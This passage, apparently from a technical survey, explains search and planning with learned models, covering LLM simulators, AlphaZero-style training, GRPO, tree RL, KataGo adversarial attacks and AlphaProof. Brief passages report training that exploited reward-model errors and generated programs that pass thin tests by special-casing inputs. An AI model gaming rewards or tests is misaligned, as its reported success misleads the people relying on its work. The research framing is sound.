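The difference between the two conditions shows that the main source of error was the simulator's inability to anticipate the opponents. It had learned the rules well enough to help with planning. No real player knows the other players' orders in advance, so the better result is an upper limit. The problem may be milder for an agent on a website that responds only to the agent's clicks.

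### A simulator that knows no more than the scorer

In WebDreamer, the same language model predicts the outcomes and rates them. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested what such predictions add by keeping a WebDreamer-style planner fixed and changing only the note that the scorer read about each action. They used ALFWorld, a text-based household game in which a planning program can compute the shortest solution from any state, so the best action is known for every decision. Each of the 1,590 decisions offered four actions, one of which could not be carried out.

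| Note about each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Own predictions, swapped between actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| What would really happen | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The scorers clearly used the notes, since true outcomes improved their choices and swapped predictions worsened them. But a model's own predictions made almost no difference.

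One decision by Llama shows how a prediction can lead to a worse choice. The agent was standing at a garbage can and could see the CD it needed. Without notes, the scorer rated taking the CD 7.34 out of 9 and "going to" the same garbage can 6.82. The prediction for this useless move said the agent would arrive and find the CD, which raised the move's rating to 7.47 and made it the top choice. When given the true outcome instead, "Nothing happens", the scorer rated the move 5.04.

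Llama predicted that 86% of the impossible actions would succeed. The two larger models did so for about a quarter, but most of their predictions of failure came in cases where their scorers already ranked the impossible action last. Predictions helped when they contained information the scorer lacked. Qwen's predictions raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points, while Llama's predictions lowered the accuracy of the two larger models by 3.3 and 2.5 points.

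Over whole games, however, Qwen completed 90.3% of 134 games with its own predictions, up from 81.3% when it rated the actions without notes, and about the same as with true outcomes (88.8%). Yet most of its predictions were wrong. When it went to a new place because it had predicted that the target object would be there, the object was there 32% of the time. With notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen at the place in question, Qwen completed 87.3% of games. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions helped mainly by restating what the agent already knew beside the relevant action, so the scorer didn't have to search a long history.

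That explanation fits Qwen better than Gemma. Gemma's success rate rose from 70.9% to 76.9% with predictions, but it reached 77.6% when it took its first choice without rating any actions. The experiments used one-step lookahead and a single run of each game, and Qwen's nine-point gain amounts to 12 games. Still, they cast doubt on the usual interpretation of WebDreamer's results. Chen and Chen cite a rise from 26.0% to 37.0% for a GPT-4o web agent. But earlier tests removed the predictions entirely, so they could not distinguish the benefit of accurate foresight from that of a written reminder.

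### A language-model prior for a MuZero-style search

Very few systems combine MuZero with a large language model. Most evidence on MuZero's learned model comes from agents with no language model, and most evidence on language models as simulators comes from planners far simpler than MCTS. The main exception is PriorZero, from May 2026, which its paper presents as the first system to combine a language-model prior with a learned dynamics model in its particular way.

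PriorZero keeps the two kinds of prediction apart. The planner is UniZero, which predicts latent states, rewards, values and policies much as MuZero does. A language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads the recent history of the game as text. It first describes the situation without recommending anything, so that it doesn't commit to an action and then justify it, and then assigns a probability to each valid action. The search mixes these probabilities with the planner's own at the root:

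$$P_{\text{root}}(a) = 0.5\,\pi_{\text{planner}}(a) + 0.5\,\pi_{\text{LM}}(a)$$

Below the root, the prior is $\pi_{\text{planner}}$ alone. The language model can read a description of the real situation at the root, but the deeper nodes are latent states with no text attached, and making up text for them would add its own bias.

The mixture can greatly change which actions the search tries. If the planner gives the right action a probability of 0.01 and the language model gives it 0.8, the root prior is 0.405. Under the settings of the earlier PUCT example, the search took about 2,700 simulations to first visit a step with a prior of 0.01, but it would visit one with a prior of 0.405 almost at once. The language model can't rule out an action, because an action it gives zero probability keeps half of the planner's probability.

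Results from He and colleagues suggest a risk in this design. The learned dynamics model is likely to be inaccurate for actions that the language model favors but the agent has rarely tried. The search may then overrate or underrate such an action. If the agent takes it, the real outcome becomes training data, so the error should shrink over time.

*PriorZero* compares the system with UniZero alone on four text adventure games, with three runs of each. PriorZero reached high scores much earlier than UniZero in Acorncourt and Omniquest. In Detective, UniZero did well early on, but PriorZero eventually overtook it. PriorZero also finished ahead in Zork. On 18 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with instructions in English, the average return was 0.82 for PriorZero and 0.79 for UniZero. The gap was widest on a level that combines several sub-tasks, where PriorZero reached 0.96 and UniZero learned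 nothing useful. These comparisons don't equalize computation, since PriorZero also runs and trains a language model with billions of parameters.

Other versions of the system show that it needs both MCTS and language-model training. Without MCTS, performance collapsed in Detective and Zork. When the language model stayed fixed, the agent started well but levelled off at a lower score. Performance also collapsed in Zork when the language model was trained from the start, while the planner's value estimates were still mostly noise.

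*PriorZero* also tried using a language model to predict the state that follows each action, as RAP and WebDreamer do. In Detective, that agent's score stayed low. The paper's explanation is that language models learn to predict the next token, whereas a planner needs predictions about whole states and actions. The unsuccessful versions had only one run each, so the result is weak evidence about language-model simulators in general.

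## Training the model on the results of its own search

Hamrick and colleagues found that most of the benefit of search in MuZero came during training. When a search finds a better step than the policy would have chosen, that step can serve as a training example. A policy that learns from many such examples should need less search later. But if the search favors an overrated step, the policy learns to favor it too.

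### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero's network plays games against itself and runs MCTS before every move. Each search turns the network's move probabilities $p$ into visit shares $\pi$. When the game ends, the rules supply the result $z$. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimizes

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

for positions from these games. The first term moves the value estimate $v$ toward the actual result, and the second moves the probabilities toward the visit shares. The updated network then plays the next games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe the same loop in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

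Imitating the search is an improvement only under certain conditions. Let $Q^p(s,a)$ be the true value of taking step $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy afterwards. A standard result in reinforcement learning guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the old one if, in every state,

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^p(s,a)\;\ge\;\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,Q^p(s,a)$$

The steps the search prefers must therefore be at least as good, on average, as those the policy would have chosen, and the network must be able to reproduce those preferences.

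In the earlier example with the overrated step C, the policy's own choices have an average true value of 0.475. Choosing steps in proportion to their visits after 40 simulations raises that average to 0.52, so training the network to imitate those visit shares would help. After 100 simulations the average falls to 0.28, and a network that imitated the visit shares would choose C 57% of the time instead of 10%.

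Real outcomes can correct this. A policy that often plays C soon loses many games, and the first term of the loss function lowers C's value estimate toward 0.10. Underrated steps are harder to correct because the search avoids them, so the network trains on few games that could raise their estimates. AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root during training, so it sometimes tries such moves.

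### How a value error confirms itself

The correction weakens when the search's own estimate replaces part of the real outcome. Suppose the value target is

$$(1-\lambda)\,z+\lambda\,v_{\text{search}}$$

If every simulation through C returns 0.80, then $v_{\text{search}}$ is 0.80, and the initial error is 0.70. If the network fits its targets exactly, each round of training multiplies the error by $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0$, one round removes the error. With $\lambda=0.9$, an error of 0.24 remains after ten rounds. With $\lambda=1$, the target is the same estimate that training should correct, so C's estimated value stays at 0.80 while the policy learns to choose C more often.

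The optimizer's curse makes this worse. If choosing high estimates adds a bias $b$ to $v_{\text{search}}$ in every round, the error settles at $\lambda b/(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda=0.9$, a bias of 0.02 produces a lasting error of 0.18. At $\lambda=1$, the error keeps growing until the estimate reaches the top of the scale, much as Thrun and Schwartz saw in Q-learning. MuZero's targets combine real rewards with the search's later estimates, so they fall between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$.

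A language model faces the same risk if a learned scorer both selects its training solutions and supplies the targets for the next scorer. An exact check on finished solutions, such as the proof checker used to train AlphaProof, tests the final result independently of the scorer. The system still has to work out which steps contributed to that result.

### DeepSeek's attempt and its alternative

DeepSeek tried to apply the AlphaZero training loop to text while developing its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers prompted a model to divide its answers into marked reasoning steps, then ran MCTS guided by a pre-trained value model. They trained both the policy and the value model on the solutions found, and repeated the process. The search could improve answers when the model was in use, but repeated training on its results did not produce the steady improvement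 they wanted.

The researchers gave two reasons why it was hard to improve the model through repeated rounds of search and training. First, text has far more possible continuations than chess, so they limited how many each node could have, which could leave the search stuck on a locally good solution. Second, the value model guided every step, but accurate values for individual steps were hard to learn. Without a better value model, the search could not supply better training data for the next round.

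DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning without a tree or a value model. For each question, the policy writes a group of 16 complete solutions. A program checks mathematical answers against known ones and runs submitted code on test cases. It also gives a reward for using the required format. If $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, the method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), computes its advantage as

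$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four of the 16 solutions are correct and all use the right format, each correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that large-scale training exploited their errors. It did use one for general helpfulness, but for the same reason it applied preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

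R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training with rule-based rewards. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason well without an explicit search. It is weaker evidence against MCTS training, because *DeepSeek-R1* reports no scores for the failed MCTS attempt and doesn't identify the model used. When DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on smaller models, it also produced no meaningful gains on AIME, so the training method may not be the only reason the results differed.

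### Search within the written reasoning

Rewarding correct answers also led the model to check steps, return to earlier points and try other approaches within its own text. It learned to use more tokens on harder problems. On 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, using fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

Training rewards backtracking only through its effect on the final answer, and the policy can still misjudge its own work. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that long reasoning sometimes gets trapped in a wrong line of argument. Sampling separate attempts from the start still helped, since taking the most frequent answer among 64 attempts raised R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%.

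A more direct approach is to write out the path of a tree search as one long text and train a model on it. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) shows how this can go wrong. Its first MCTS trace for one mathematics problem contained too much repetition and backtracking, including backtracking from states with a value estimate of 1.0, probably because of the exploration bonus. Training on such traces could teach a model to abandon good steps. Estimating values by rollouts also took up to 20 million tokens per tree, which cost about $100.

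### Training on searched solutions

Other researchers have had more success training on search results. ReST-MCTS* and rStar-Math used learned scores of individual steps to help find solutions for training. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) instead used a checker that compared final answers with known ones. Correct solutions received +1, and wrong or incomplete ones received −1.

They started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already been through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. To limit computation, they searched only on problems that the model solved in fewer than a quarter of its attempts, and stored correct solutions for reuse. When a search found no correct solution, they trained the model against the wrong solution it had been most confident in. The table compares this with further training on ordinary samples.

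| Further training | Extra steps | GPU hours | Average accuracy on six mathematics sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 61.70% |
| Ordinary sampling | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary sampling, with a penalty for drifting from an earlier policy | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

DeepSearch gained more than the longest ordinary run with less than a fifth of the computation, but its gain was only 1.25 points. The results also depended heavily on the details of the search and training. Wu and colleagues' first version lowered accuracy to 60.27%, although they describe this as limited improvement.

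The first and final versions used the same exact check, so errors in judging final answers can't explain the difference. In the first version, when right and wrong solutions shared a step, a failure could cancel the credit that the step had earned from a success. For example, if a step had a value of 0.5 and a later failure contributed −0.5, its value fell to 0. The revised rule kept it at 0.5. With this change and the final answer's reward applied to every step, accuracy reached 61.38%. Giving each step separate credit, centering the rewards differently and changing the rule for choosing which node to expand raised it to 62.95%.

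Training against confident mistakes also helped. Accuracy fell to 62.09% when Wu and colleagues chose a random wrong solution instead, and to 61.90% when they chose the one the model was least confident in. The model is more likely to repeat a confident mistake, so correcting one should improve more of its future answers.

### Trees compared with groups of samples

Several newer methods keep GRPO's basic approach but let solutions share an opening and branch later. The tree makes it possible to give different credit to different parts of a solution. *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (2026) defines the credit for a segment as the change in success rate between its two ends:

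$$\hat A=\hat V(\text{end})-\hat V(\text{start})$$

Suppose eight solutions share an opening and half of them are correct. If three of the four that take one branch are correct, the segment leading to that branch gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. GRPO would give every part of an incorrect solution the same negative credit, including its good opening. But the 0.75 success rate comes from only four solutions, so its standard error is about 0.22, almost as large as the credit itself.

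The next table shows three comparisons between training with trees and training with independent groups. In their study of visit counts, Zhang and colleagues also trained two policies for competition mathematics each way and tested them without search. *Maximizing Rollout Informativeness under a Fixed Budget* (2026) compared GRPO with its tree version, Tree-GRPO, using 16 complete solutions per question for both. In *EPIG-Tree*, Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi (2026) used the word game Wordle and placed branches where they expected the most useful training signal per unit of computation.

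| Test | Independent groups | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| Five competition sets, Qwen2.5-7B | 21.63% | 22.33% |
| Five competition sets, Qwen3-4B | 51.96% | 53.29% |
| AIME 2025, 16 solutions per question | 27.7% | 29.1% |
| MATH-500, 16 solutions per question | 63.1% | 67.2% |
| Wordle | 79.0% | 85.0% |

The gains in competition mathematics are about one point. Zhang and colleagues got larger gains from running MCTS at test time, which raised the average accuracy of the policies trained on independent groups by 5.9 and 7.7 points. But that search ran up to 128 iterations per problem, which takes much more computation than generating a single answer.

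Trees can also reduce the variety of the training data. *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* tested two existing tree methods on three models and found that they performed about as well as GRPO and its variants. Its own method branches where the likely next words differ most in meaning, and starts half of its solutions from scratch. With Qwen3-8B, its coverage with eight samples was 55.75%, compared with 49.64% for GRPO. Without the fresh starts, coverage fell to 49.27%. These figures use the best score each method reached on each test set during training, which favors lucky results.

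A method's advantage at one model size may shrink at another. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) reports that Tree-GRPO completed 86.7% of agent tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but 77.3% with a 3-billion-parameter model, where it beat GRPO by 4.4 percentage points. Tree-GRPO also used more tokens than any other method tested.

### Planning with a perfect model

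Search can also interfere with learning when a system uses it to collect training data but trains its value estimates for a different policy. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in simulated robots. They began by showing that search can fail even with a perfect dynamics model and a perfect value function.

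Their example is a chain of states with a reward at the end. In each state, one of $A$ actions moves forward, and all the others lead to a permanent dead end. A planner samples $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions and chooses the one with the highest value. Its chance of finding any sequence that avoids the dead end is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With ten actions and 1,000 sequences, the planner's chance of success is 63% when it looks three steps ahead, but about one in ten million when it looks ten ahead. Choosing the next action with the highest exact value would succeed every time.

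The example depends on the planner choosing actions at random. A policy that picked the right action with probability 0.9 would produce a correct ten-step sequence 35% of the time, and 1,000 samples would almost certainly include one. Better proposals can therefore make the search succeed, but work on the dynamics model can't, because that model is already perfect.

### The same planner in two robot agents

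Chang and colleagues then compared two agents with similar learned dynamics models. TD-MPC2 normally plans before it acts, while MR.Q acts directly from its policy network. They tested both with and without the same planner. It samples action sequences, predicts three steps ahead, and adds the predicted rewards to a value estimate for the final state:

$$V=\sum_{t=0}^{2}\gamma^t \hat r_t+\gamma^3 Q(\hat s_3,\pi(\hat s_3))$$

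The agent takes the first action of a highly rated sequence and then plans again. Planning improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of 17 tasks, but it made MR.Q worse on 16 of the same 17. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand, planning raised TD-MPC2's return by 234 and lowered MR.Q's by 757. The two agents' dynamics models had comparable errors, so those errors could not explain the difference.

The cause Chang and colleagues propose is a mismatch in how the agents learn values. Both use the target

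$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

The planner chose the action $a$ in the recorded data, but the target uses the action $\pi(s')$ that the policy network would choose next. If the robot has rarely taken that action in similar states, the action's value estimate may be badly wrong, with few recorded outcomes to correct it. Using the planner to choose the action in every target would remove the mismatch, but would require a separate search for each of the 256 examples in a training batch.

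When the planner collected MR.Q's data, the value function overestimated returns on nearly every task. Planning helped only on the task with the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 generally overestimated less, except on the tasks where planning hurt its performance.

AlphaZero reduces this mismatch by training its policy to imitate the search. Three extensions of TD-MPC2 take a similar approach, but Chang and colleagues found that the planner's choices changed much more during training than the policy network's did. This makes the planner an unstable target for the policy to imitate. Their system, MRS.Q, keeps the policy's training unchanged and makes the value estimates more pessimistic.

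### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

MRS.Q trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,10}Q_i(s',\pi(s'))$$

The planner also takes the minimum of the ten value estimates when it scores the end of a sequence. If the estimates have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the minimum is about $1.54\sigma$ below their average. This lowers the score by 0.08 when $\sigma=0.05$ and by 0.46 when $\sigma=0.3$. The planner is therefore less likely to choose actions for which the estimates differ widely, as they often do when data is scarce. Taking the minimum doesn't help if all ten estimates have the same error.

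The table gives average scores on more than 50 tasks. The Gym scores are relative to an older algorithm, and the others are returns divided by 1,000.

| Tasks | MR.Q | MR.Q with planning | TD-MPC2 | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Humanoid with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

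Planning without the repair helped on one group, the humanoid with hands, but MRS.Q gained much more there. MRS.Q was only slightly better than MR.Q on Gym, and on the Control Suite it remained slightly worse than MR.Q without planning.

MRS.Q changed a few other settings, but further tests suggest that taking the minimum matters. With two value functions instead of ten, the score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on the humanoid with hands. Using the average instead of the minimum during planning lowered these scores by 0.33 and 0.19. Taking the minimum of ten value functions in TD-MPC2 raised scores by only 0.02 to 0.11.

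Ten value functions and a planner take much more computation than MR.Q alone. Chang and colleagues tested only continuous control with a three-step horizon, so the results don't show whether the same fix would work for a language model's reasoning.

### A blind spot that survived self-play

KataGo avoids the main errors described so far. Its search uses the exact rules of Go, its policy is trained to imitate the search, and its value estimates are trained on actual game results. Wang and colleagues still beat it by training an attacker against a fixed copy. The attacker could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

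The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which is enough for it to play far better than any human. The attacker won 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million, although these two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

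A Go expert learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. People have also used it to beat other leading Go programs.

Self-play supplies correct results only for the games the program plays. If both sides misjudge the same kind of position, neither side's search favors moves that lead to it, so training may rarely produce the losses that would correct the value estimate.

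KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with these rings. The original attack stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it then won 47% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense. They also tried a broader defense. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the improved defender.

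| Defense | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Tricking KataGo into giving up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on more attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
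| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defenses worked well against the attacks used in training but poorly against variations. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the separately trained attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the defender's training computation to learn a successful attack. To a human player, the ring attacks differ only subtly, and none is harder to defend against than the others.

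Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained it to professional strength, but ring attacks beat that version too. The team now suspects that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own strengths and habits is unlikely to explore positions that both misjudge.

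## Exact checks and search methods that allow for scoring errors

The rules of Go determine the winner exactly, but only after the game, when KataGo can no longer take back a move. A proof-search program can run its check before it commits to anything. If the checker rejects an attempt, the program tries another, and the rejected one does no harm.

### Searching until a check accepts

If a search returns only solutions that an exact check has accepted, everything it returns is correct, though a bad scorer can still send it down useless branches. A search with a larger budget never solves fewer problems, as long as it also tries everything the smaller search tried. A wider beam doesn't always do that, so it can fail on a problem that a narrower one solved.

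When an exact check tests every solution, a bad scorer only slows the search. If the policy writes a correct solution once in 1,000 attempts and a misleading scorer lowers this to once in 20,000, the average search takes 20 times as many attempts. A developer can limit the slowdown by splitting compute equally between guided search and plain sampling, and returning the first solution that passes. This takes at most twice the compute the faster method would need alone. It doesn't work without an exact check, because the developer would then need a scorer to choose between the two methods' answers.

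Permanent pruning is more dangerous than delay. Once a beam search has dropped every viable path, the check has nothing correct left to accept.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies this idea to mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as inspired by AlphaZero, with the formal language Lean in place of a board game. A step in Lean is a command that transforms the current goal, for instance by splitting it into cases. Lean then returns the remaining goals or an error message. The search needs no dynamics model because Lean computes the next state exactly. Lean also recognizes a finished proof.

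AlphaZero gets new positions by playing itself, but a prover needs a supply of statements to prove. According to Nature Asia, AlphaProof was trained by first automatically translating 80 million statements into formal language, then using reinforcement learning to learn to prove them. These statements came from about 1 million problems in ordinary language, or roughly 80 formal versions per problem, and the network guiding the tree search has 3 billion parameters, according to DAIR.AI's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. On representative Olympiad problems, the translator succeeded at the first attempt 60% of the time.

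A wrong translation does little harm in training, because any proof that Lean accepts is still a valid proof of the translated statement. It matters when someone wants the answer to the original question. Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody has to check separately that the formal statement means the same thing as the question.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a combined score of 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of 609 contestants reached. Each problem is worth seven points, so they must have earned full marks on the four they solved.

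These results don't show how much the tree search contributed. The trained prover in *Reap*, for example, hardly needed to search on the easier problems. A famous proof by an AI system also isn't evidence that the system used tree search at all.

### Chess without a rule book

Search can keep helping without an exact check. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model only on game positions written as text. Given a position and a move, the model writes the next position, lists the legal moves, estimates the chance of winning after each, and recognizes when the game is over. MCTS then uses these outputs instead of a game program, except in Hex, where the model had not learned to track positions well enough.

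The table gives Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. The chess column uses the scale of an established list of chess programs. In the other two columns, a basic MCTS with random rollouts has a rating of zero.

| Simulations per move | Chess | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 2,988 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 3,088 | 428 | 1,002 |
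| 500 | 3,131 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | – | – |

The chess figures are estimates, relative to a list for fast games that the language-model search would be too slow to play. In Connect Four and Hex, the version without search also used a cruder way of turning the model's output into a score, which in chess lowered its strength by about 50 points. Strength still rose with every increase in the search budget, even though learned estimates supplied both the values and, in chess and Connect Four, the positions.

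The accuracy of those estimates probably explains this. The model learned to judge chess positions from the win probabilities of Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human. On a sample of chess puzzles, the model's error rate in writing the next position rounded to zero. On randomly generated boards unlike anything in real play, it was right 99.6% of the time. At that rate, about 4% of ten-move lines would contain a mistake if errors are independent. The model can't have achieved these results by memorizing past games, since almost none of the positions it reached between moves 20 and 50 were in its training data.

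The search has little protection against a bad value estimate. Schultz and colleagues computed the priors from the same win probabilities, adding a small equal share for every legal move. In the earlier three-step example, the prior delayed the search's first visit to step C, but here an overrated move also gets a high prior, so the prior can't delay the first visit. The search also gives a value of minus infinity to any output it can't parse, which catches garbled text but misses a readable board with a piece on the wrong square.

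Schultz and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write out a small search tree within its answer. This version played better with larger trees. In one position its first choice was wrong, but it found the only winning move by writing out the replies to its top three moves. Both versions depend on game programs to label the training positions. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to build comparable value functions for general conversation, where nothing like Stockfish exists.

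### Checks that accept wrong answers

Many checks that look exact are incomplete. A program can pass a thin test suite and still fail on inputs the tests don't cover. The suite is then a scorer with errors, and repeated attempts will produce incorrect programs that pass it.

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability $p$, and is wrong but passes the tests with probability $f$. Correct programs always pass. If the system keeps sampling until something passes, the result is correct with probability

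$$\frac{p}{p+f}$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. With $f = 0.02$, a problem that the policy solves half the time ends in a correct program 96% of the time, but one that it solves once in 1,000 attempts does so only 5% of the time. The next table shows the results for an even mix of these two kinds of problem.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Problems with a passing program | Problems with a correct program returned | Share of returned programs that are correct |
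|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 25% | 93% |
| 10 | 60% | 49% | 82% |
| 100 | 94% | 50% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Nearly all the correct programs appear within the first ten attempts. After that, extra attempts mostly replace visible failures with wrong programs that pass, so the pass rate climbs to 100% while the true success rate stays near 50%. On a problem that is still unsolved, one more attempt is worthwhile only if $p$ times the benefit of a correct program exceeds $f$ times the damage from a wrong one. On the hard problems here, $f$ is 20 times as large as $p$, so sampling should stop if the damage from a wrong program is more than a twentieth of the benefit of a correct one.

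Better tests help most on hard problems. Cutting $f$ from 0.02 to 0.0002 raises the share of correct results on the hard half from 5% to 83%. Good tests matter even more for guided search than for independent sampling. If a guided search scores programs by the number of tests they pass, it will build on programs that pass for the wrong reason, such as those that treat the test inputs as special cases, and $f$ will rise as the search proceeds.

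### Noise that more samples can remove

When no exact check is available, the right remedy depends on the kind of error. Averaging several ratings or rollouts reduces random error, and Sequential Halving saves compute by using most of those ratings or rollouts on the candidates that score closest to the best.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, studied a less obvious random error, which comes from estimating the policy's probabilities by sampling. Their beam search adds one token at a time and ranks unfinished answers by the policy's log-probabilities. A reward model scores only the finished answers. The search can't read the probabilities directly, so it draws $N$ samples and counts how often each token appears. A token with a true probability of one in 100,000 that appears once in 100 draws gets an estimate of 0.01, which is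 a thousand times too high. When there are enough rare tokens, some will appear in the sample, and they can push the right token out of the beam.

They fix this by discarding any token whose frequency falls below a threshold. They proved that if the right token has probability $1/C$ and the other conditions are held fixed, ordinary beam search can need about $C^2$ samples at each step, while the filtered version needs only about $C$. The proof for ordinary beam search uses a case with far more than 6 million possible next steps, which is more than the number of tokens in any language model's vocabulary. There are that many options when each step is a whole sentence, but sentences repeat so rarely that counting them gives little information about their probabilities.

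The theorem also bounds how far the expected quality of the chosen answer can fall below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \Pr(\text{best answer dropped}) + \epsilon_{\text{best}} + 2\,\epsilon\sqrt{\bar C}$$

Drawing more samples shrinks the first term but doesn't change the other two, which depend on the reward model. Here $\epsilon_{\text{best}}$ is the reward model's error on the best answer, $\epsilon$ is its root-mean-square error over the policy's ordinary answers, and $1/\bar C$ is the probability that the policy writes the best answer in a single attempt.

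The last term can be large even for an accurate reward model. If the best answer has a probability of one in 10,000 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the term equals 2, which makes the bound uninformative. Mistakes on rare answers have little effect on the average error. The reward model could give the maximum reward to a worthless answer that is as rare as the best one, and its root-mean-square error would still be only 0.01. He, Cheng and colleagues also constructed cases in which the shortfall is about this large. An incomplete test suite has the same weakness, since its average error can be low even when a few wrong programs pass.

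The guarantee rests on the strong assumption that, at every length, the policy gives the beginning of the best answer a higher average log-probability per token than any other beginning, by at least a fixed margin. The next token of the best answer is then always the policy's most likely one, so a system that could read the probabilities would find the best answer without search, by taking the most likely token each time. The theorem therefore covers errors in estimating the policy's probabilities but not errors in the probabilities themselves, such as those behind the empty translations that Stahlberg and Byrne found. In tests on a simulated language model with a noisy reward model, the filtered search had its largest lead on the hardest problems.

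### Errors that repeated scoring leaves in place

In *PAC-CF*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether averaging corrects errors in a language model's ratings. They used 24 travelling-salesman problems, in which the task is to find the shortest tour through 50 cities. An exact solver found the best tour, and the language model Ministral-3-14B rated candidate cities for the next stop. The table covers the decisions where the best tour does not go to the nearest city.

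| Ratings averaged per city | Average gap between the top rating and the right city's | Average rank of the right city | Right city dropped when keeping the top 4 | Right city dropped when keeping the top 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 | 5.11 | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| 16 | 12.3 | 5.11 | 64.4% | 39.1% |

Averaging narrowed the gap in ratings but did not change the right city's rank. At these decisions, keeping the top four cities discarded the best tour at least once in all 24 problems, and keeping six discarded it in 23. Some of the discarded tours may have had nearly equal substitutes, so these figures may overstate the loss in tour length. They are still strong evidence of systematic error, because averaging would have reduced random error and moved the right city up the ranking.

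A search can still prune safely when its ratings have a systematic error of limited size, provided it uses a wide enough margin. Suppose averaging has removed the noise and each remaining rating is off by at most $L$. Two equally good candidates can then differ by up to $2L$ in their ratings, so the search should drop a candidate only if it trails another by more than $2L$. The errors can also shrink a real difference by up to $2L$, so the search is certain to drop a worse candidate only if its true value is lower by more than $4L$. With $L = 5$ on a 100-point scale, the true difference must be more than 20 points.

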